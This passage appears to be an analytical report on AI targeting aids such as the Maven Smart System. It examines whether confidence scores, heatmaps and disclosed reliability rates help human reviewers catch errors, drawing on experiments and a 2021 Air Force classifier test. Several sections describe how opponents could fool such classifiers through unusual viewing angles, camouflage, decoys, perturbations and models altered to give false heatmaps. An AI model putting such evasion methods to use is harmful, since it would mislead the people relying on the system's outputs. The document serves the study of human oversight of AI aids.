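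The best-known system in use is the US military's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes the current version as an overlay that combines sensor data, satellite images and information on troops, and offers commanders options for striking a target. Much of what the public knows about it comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project. In Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), she says that every US combatant command uses the system and that it supports operations against Iran. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), she compares it to a "Google Earth for war", a map whose white dots give details such as elevation, coordinates, what is there and whether it is friendly or hostile.

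That description gives each dot an identity but doesn't mention confidence scores or heatmaps. A public description may not cover everything operators see, so it doesn't establish whether Maven's users get either cue.

### Pace and visibility in 2026

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven. She says it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Far fewer targets are struck. Newsmax cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the US campaign against Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The Trump administration's total of 11,000 targets by the war's 32nd day is consistent with that estimate, averaging about 350 a day.

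The processing figure doesn't show how long a person looks at each target, because that depends on the number of reviewers. One person reviewing 5,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have under nine seconds for each, while a hundred people sharing the work would have over 14 minutes. Without the staffing figures, outsiders can't tell which is closer to practice.

Palantir, which runs Maven, makes a stronger claim about speed. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. He also said US service members were becoming 50 times more productive than the adversary. If one person really handled 2,000 targets in two weeks of 12-hour days, each target got about five minutes. These are a supplier's figures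 about its own product, and neither Palantir nor the Pentagon would comment to Newsmax on Maven's performance.

Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who started out sceptical of the system and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little way to see why the software had flagged them. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Both accounts can be true, since a person can make the final decision without checking anything. But this is one soldier's experience, retold by a reporter, and it doesn't show how often reviewers accept wrong targets.

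There is little public evidence on whether Maven makes targeting more accurate. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) disputes the claim that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy, and finds no evidence for it. The rise in deaths doesn't by itself show that Maven caused them, because a heavier campaign kills more people at the same error rate. Democracy Now! reported that at the end of March 2026 the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role in a US strike on an Iranian girls' school that killed over 170 people. Even if it did, the cause could be an outdated database entry or a wrong coordinate, which a confidence score or heatmap for an image would not reveal.

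### Right a quarter of the time and 90% confident

A US Air Force test from 2021 is the clearest public example of a misleading score in a military classifier. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a talk in which Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior official for intelligence and surveillance, described the test. An experimental target-recognition program had learned from oblique views of one surface-to-surface missile. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence implied that it was right 90% of the time.

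The Air Force program's failure involved no attacker. Simpson blamed the training data, which didn't include anything like the second sensor's view. The failure is therefore similar to those Lehmann and colleagues found on cloudy satellite images. If 90% was the program's average confidence score, its expected calibration error was at least 0.65. Lehmann and colleagues measured errors of that size under the heaviest cloud, so the Air Force result isn't unusual for a classifier on unfamiliar images. However, the figures are a general's spoken approximations, and he didn't say how many images the program was tested on.

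Armed forces will find this problem hard to avoid. If a car maker's classifier fails at an unusual angle, the company can send out vehicles to photograph more pedestrians, but armed forces cannot send vehicles to photograph Chinese or Russian missile launchers. Developers therefore generate synthetic images from the real ones they have. These can cover new angles but may leave out whatever makes a real launcher look different from above.

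An opponent could exploit the same weakness without computing a perturbation or knowing anything about the network. They would only need to put a launcher where the sensor gets a view that was rare in training, or cover it so that its outline changes. As in the Air Force test, a reviewer would see a wrong label with a high score, and couldn't tell from the score whether bad luck or an opponent had caused the error.

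### What rules and proposals ask for

The usual proposed remedy is to give the operator more information. In the United States, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the directive requires human judgment over the use of force. It also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Neither requirement mandates confidence scores or heatmaps. The directive applies to weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only proposes targets to people.

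In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends a ban on those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Explaining a weapon's effects takes more than a heatmap, which shows only which pixels raised a score. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which the ICRC wrote with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes three areas of control: limits on the weapon, limits on the environment in which forces use it, and the interaction between people and machines. A limit on the environment, such as a rule that keeps a weapon out of towns, still protects people when the reviewer believes a wrong label.

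Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, want teams of soldiers and software to use explainable AI to make models more transparent, so that operators can make better decisions in fast-moving situations. They also want designers to keep operators' mental workload under control. These aims conflict because every explanation takes time to read. If checking a heatmap took five seconds, checking heatmaps for 5,000 targets a day would take almost seven hours of reviewers' time.

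*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* makes a more specific demand. Combat identification means working out what an object on the battlefield is, and above all whether it is friendly or hostile. The proposal requires software for this task to convey its uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the person using it. Softmax can't keep these apart. A score of 0.5 each for "tank" and "truck" may mean that the picture shows features of both, or that it shows nothing useful at all. A belief model can assign part of its belief to a set of answers instead of a single one:

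| | Tank | Truck | Tank or truck, can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Hardly any evidence | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Both sets of invented figures would become 0.5 and 0.5 if the software split the undecided part equally. A reviewer might look more closely when evidence conflicts, and ask for another sensor when evidence is missing. For the Air Force program, a large value in the last column would have been the right output. But the software has to compute that value from the image. The methods Zeng and colleagues attacked were also meant to recognise unfamiliar pictures, and small perturbations defeated several of them.

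The best argument for explanations is that the artillery targeter, who accepts one target after another without seeing any reason, has nothing to question. With a reason on the screen, the soldier could at least notice when it made no sense, though whether people actually do so has to be tested.

### Why an explanation may not help

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that a system with explanations can remain just as opaque in use as one without. The explanations help only if the operator already trusts both the system and its explanations, so they can't create that trust. He adds that a wrong or misleading explanation may damage trust more than having none, because the system has failed at something it was presented as able to do. Without explanations, it is at least clear to operators that they have to judge some things alone. Wood accepts that careful designs may reduce some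 risks, and he doesn't reject explainable AI.

No experiment supports his point about damaged trust, and the evidence on heatmaps suggests otherwise. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* found little sign that people become suspicious when a heatmap looks wrong. During an attack, a loss of trust would even be useful. The greater danger is an explanation that looks right and leads the reviewer to accept a label more quickly.

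Wood would rather have soldiers build trust through testing and long familiarity, as a handler does with a dog. Someone who works with a system every day may sense when conditions are likely to make it fail. That familiarity could help with recurring weaknesses, such as poor results in low sun, if operators learn afterwards which answers were wrong. In targeting, they may never find out. An adaptive opponent also looks for errors that occur under conditions the operator considers safe. Testing has a similar limit, since the Air Force program would have looked reliable as long as its testers kept to the oblique angle.

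He also separates a system's ability to find enemy vehicles from whether it takes account of nearby civilians. Confidence scores and heatmaps concern only the first. A score of 0.97 for "tank" and a heatmap on the hull can both be accurate when a school is next to the tank. A reviewer who reads the score as confidence in the strike has misunderstood it, even when the input isn't adversarial.

*Trusted Partners*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers one reason so much of this remains untested. Defence research has focused less on trust between people and machines than on technical features meant to build trust into a system, such as explainability and robustness. CSET calls these features necessary but not sufficient. At the September 2026 hearing that Oliverio covers, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough for real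 control over decisions made with AI. If the person approving a target lacks both time and information, a better explanation adds information but takes time to read.

### Telling operators how reliable an aid is

Experiments on combat identification have mostly tested a simpler form of transparency, telling people how often the aid is right. In a 2009 study, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used a simulated aid that checked whether a soldier carried a working friendly transponder. If it found none, it returned "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend with broken equipment. Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their decisions to it better than those who didn't.

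Knocton and colleagues later tested disclosure with sonar images. Their 70 participants, recruited at a Canadian university, played naval commanders and searched for mines on the seabed. Half the images contained a mine. In some rounds, an aid drew boxes around suspected mines. The aid was right on 83% of images throughout, but the researchers varied the kind of error it made. The likelihood ratio in the table is the factor by which a box raises the odds that a mine is present.

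| Setting of the aid | Mines that get a box | Mine-free images that get a box | Likelihood ratio of a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 78% | 12% | 6.5 |
| Many false alarms | 90% | 24% | 3.8 |

The researchers told half the participants the aid's false-alarm rate. These participants trusted the aid more and were about equally ready to report a mine under both settings, while the uninformed group reported mines more readily under the setting that drew more boxes. Knowing the rate didn't make participants better at telling mines from other objects.

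This is to be expected, because a single rate applies to every box. An operator who knows it can judge how much weight to give boxes in general, but still can't tell which ones are false. A confidence score could help because it varies by object, but an attacker can change it. The disclosed rate can also become outdated. If an opponent scattered enough decoys to double the false alarms from 12% to 24% while the aid found as many mines as before, the likelihood ratio of a box would drop from 6.5 to 3.25. Operators would still be using the old figure, and the experiment suggests that knowing a figure makes them trust the aid more.

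The aid didn't help much. Participants were right on 81% or 82% of images with it. Without it, they were right on 70% in their first round and 84% once they had practised. When the aid gave many false alarms, they distinguished mines from other objects significantly worse than they later did alone. They were students with a few hours' experience at most, so the result may not hold for trained sonar operators. But it shows that a fairly accurate aid can fail to improve a person's decisions even when no one is trying to fool it.

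Bryant and Smith (2011) found a similar limit in experiments for the Canadian defence department on aids that help soldiers on foot tell friend from foe. A ten-second data delay sharply reduced the value of a position-tracking aid, whether or not users knew about the delay. A walking soldier moves about 15 metres in that time, and users who know about the delay still can't tell in which direction. Similarly, a warning that confidence scores may be false doesn't restore the missing information.

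Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, tested displays that draw target markers over a soldier's view. False markers did more harm than missing ones. Users may also fail to notice that they are performing worse, so asking them whether an aid helps isn't a sufficient test.

### Operators checking drone alerts

An experiment from August 2026 bears more directly on explanations. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) had 57 people check alerts about cyberattacks on drones. (This is not the Nguyen team that ran the dog-breed experiment.) The software classified network traffic and flight data, not images. One group saw only the software's verdict. Another had a dashboard showing, among other things, how much each measurement contributed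 and what would have changed the verdict. The third could ask a language model about the same evidence.

Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, of which the software had 14 right and six wrong. The researchers chose alerts for which the confidence score was a poor guide, including high scores on wrong answers and low scores on right ones. A confidence attack has a similar effect on a review queue, although nobody had manipulated these scores.

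| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the software's right answer after a wrong one of their own | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own right answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final answers that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations made people more accurate, but the dashboard group did only slightly better than the 70% someone would have scored by accepting every verdict without looking. When the software was wrong, which is the case that matters under attack, people with either kind of explanation gave up far more of their own correct answers than people without one.

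The agreement and accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how often people accepted right and wrong verdicts, assuming they simply accepted or rejected each one. By this estimate, they accepted about 76% of the right verdicts without explanations and 93% with either the dashboard or the language model. They accepted about 70% of the wrong verdicts without explanations, 70% with the dashboard and 80% with the language model. On this reading, the dashboard helped people accept right verdicts but made no difference with wrong ones. The figures for people's own right answers look worse for the dashboard, but they cover only alerts that a person had judged correctly at first. The published averages aren't enough to tell which picture is more accurate, but neither suggests that explanations helped people catch errors.

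The statistics warrant some caution because results varied widely within each group, and the test statistics for agreement and switching are several times larger than such averages would normally give with 19 people per group. The fall from 57% to 11% is still big enough to take seriously, but the rise from 35% to 50% could be chance. Participants had experience with AI, but the study doesn't describe them as military operators.

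Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept and hid its uncertainty. They propose slowing operators down when the software's confidence is low, for example by having them match its claim to a specific trend in the data before confirming it. They didn't test this, and it wouldn't slow operators down when the software gives a wrong answer a high confidence score.

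### Which civilian findings carry over

The findings about the software apply most directly to military review because they don't depend on who is looking at the screen. If an attacker can give errors high confidence scores, the scores are a poor warning sign for military reviewers as well as for students. The published success rates apply less directly because they come mostly from ordinary photographs, with exact control over pixel values. Military sensors also record infrared, radar and sonar, and an opponent can often change only the scene. The research shows that such attacks are possible, but a force would have to measure how often they work on its own sensors.

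Lay people often couldn't identify the dog breeds themselves, so their results are probably too pessimistic for analysts who see clear pictures of familiar vehicles. The results are a better guide when the vehicle covers a few dozen pixels or is a type the analyst has never seen. Professional training alone isn't enough, since a biased model also misled clinicians. The relevant measure is how well analysts identify the object without the aid, which a force can test cheaply by hiding the aid's answer.

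Confidence scores and heatmaps don't help even an expert spot a good decoy. If an inflatable tank looks like a tank, the classifier will label it "tank" with a high score, and a faithful heatmap will highlight the turret. The network is working normally, and its answer is wrong only because the object isn't what it looks like. To find that out, a reviewer needs other information, such as heat from an engine or tracks in the mud.

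Participants in the online experiments could usually study a picture for as long as they liked. A reviewer with only a few seconds has less chance to form an independent view and more reason to go by the score, which is the easiest thing to read. In the study by Fan and colleagues, people who relied on an AI system's explanation trusted wrong answers as much as right ones. Time pressure would probably make more reviewers do the same. It could also make them ignore heatmaps altogether, in which case the heatmaps would neither help nor harm. The direction of the effect is a reasonable guess, but no experiment described here measured its size.

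Two thirds of the labels in the dog-breed experiment were wrong, as were 30% of the drone alerts. If an opponent alters only one target in a thousand, reviewers have much less reason to stay alert, and most of their objections will be mistaken. People who saw ImageNet pictures with only a score rejected 71% of adversarial labels and 14% of correct ones. If ten of 10,000 targets were adversarial and there were no other errors, reviewers with those rejection rates would reject seven adversarial labels and about 1,400 correct ones, so only about one objection in 200 would be justified. Knocton and colleagues describe the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Reviewers could stop trusting their own doubts in the same way, especially if every objection delays an operation.

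An average rate also doesn't show when attacks happen. An opponent has no reason to spread them evenly over 10,000 targets and may save them for the most important convoy. A reviewer who has learned over weeks that the aid is nearly always right would then face several attacks in an hour.

Some attacks on civilian systems would be hard to repeat in war. The black-box attacks on heatmaps needed thousands of queries, which an enemy can't send to a classified system. It can observe which of its vehicles come under fire, but that feedback is slow and unreliable. A captured copy of the software, or someone inside the supply chain, would remove this obstacle. Even without such access, the enemy knows exactly what its own vehicles are and can try out changes on them, an advantage that most attackers of civilian systems lack.

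Whether explanations help also depends on the opponent's aim. Nearly all the experiments with people tested whether they would accept a wrong label. A force that wants to hide a tank needs the aid to find nothing, which leaves no label, score or heatmap to review. In the sonar experiment, people looked at every image, so they could still find a mine that had no box. An analyst with 179 data feeds can't do that and will mostly see what the software selects. Explanations offer no protection against hiding, and the only check is to have people search a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing.

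The case for heatmaps is stronger before deployment. In civilian studies, they helped people most consistently at finding bias in a classifier. Testers with weeks to examine hundreds of heatmaps could find out whether a missile detector relies on shadows that appear only at an oblique angle, the kind of flaw that may have caused the Air Force result. Testers also avoid the time pressure, and an enemy can't choose their test images. But this use still depends on nobody having tampered with the model, since Heo and colleagues altered models to produce false heatmaps with hardly any change in accuracy.

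A military force could adapt the experiment suggested earlier for buyers, using trained analysts, a time limit and real vehicles altered with paint, nets or printed patterns. Altered vehicles would have to be rare enough to resemble real operations. If one target in a hundred is altered, each group must make 35,000 judgements to produce 350 on altered targets. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 194 hours, or roughly ten hours for each of 20 analysts.
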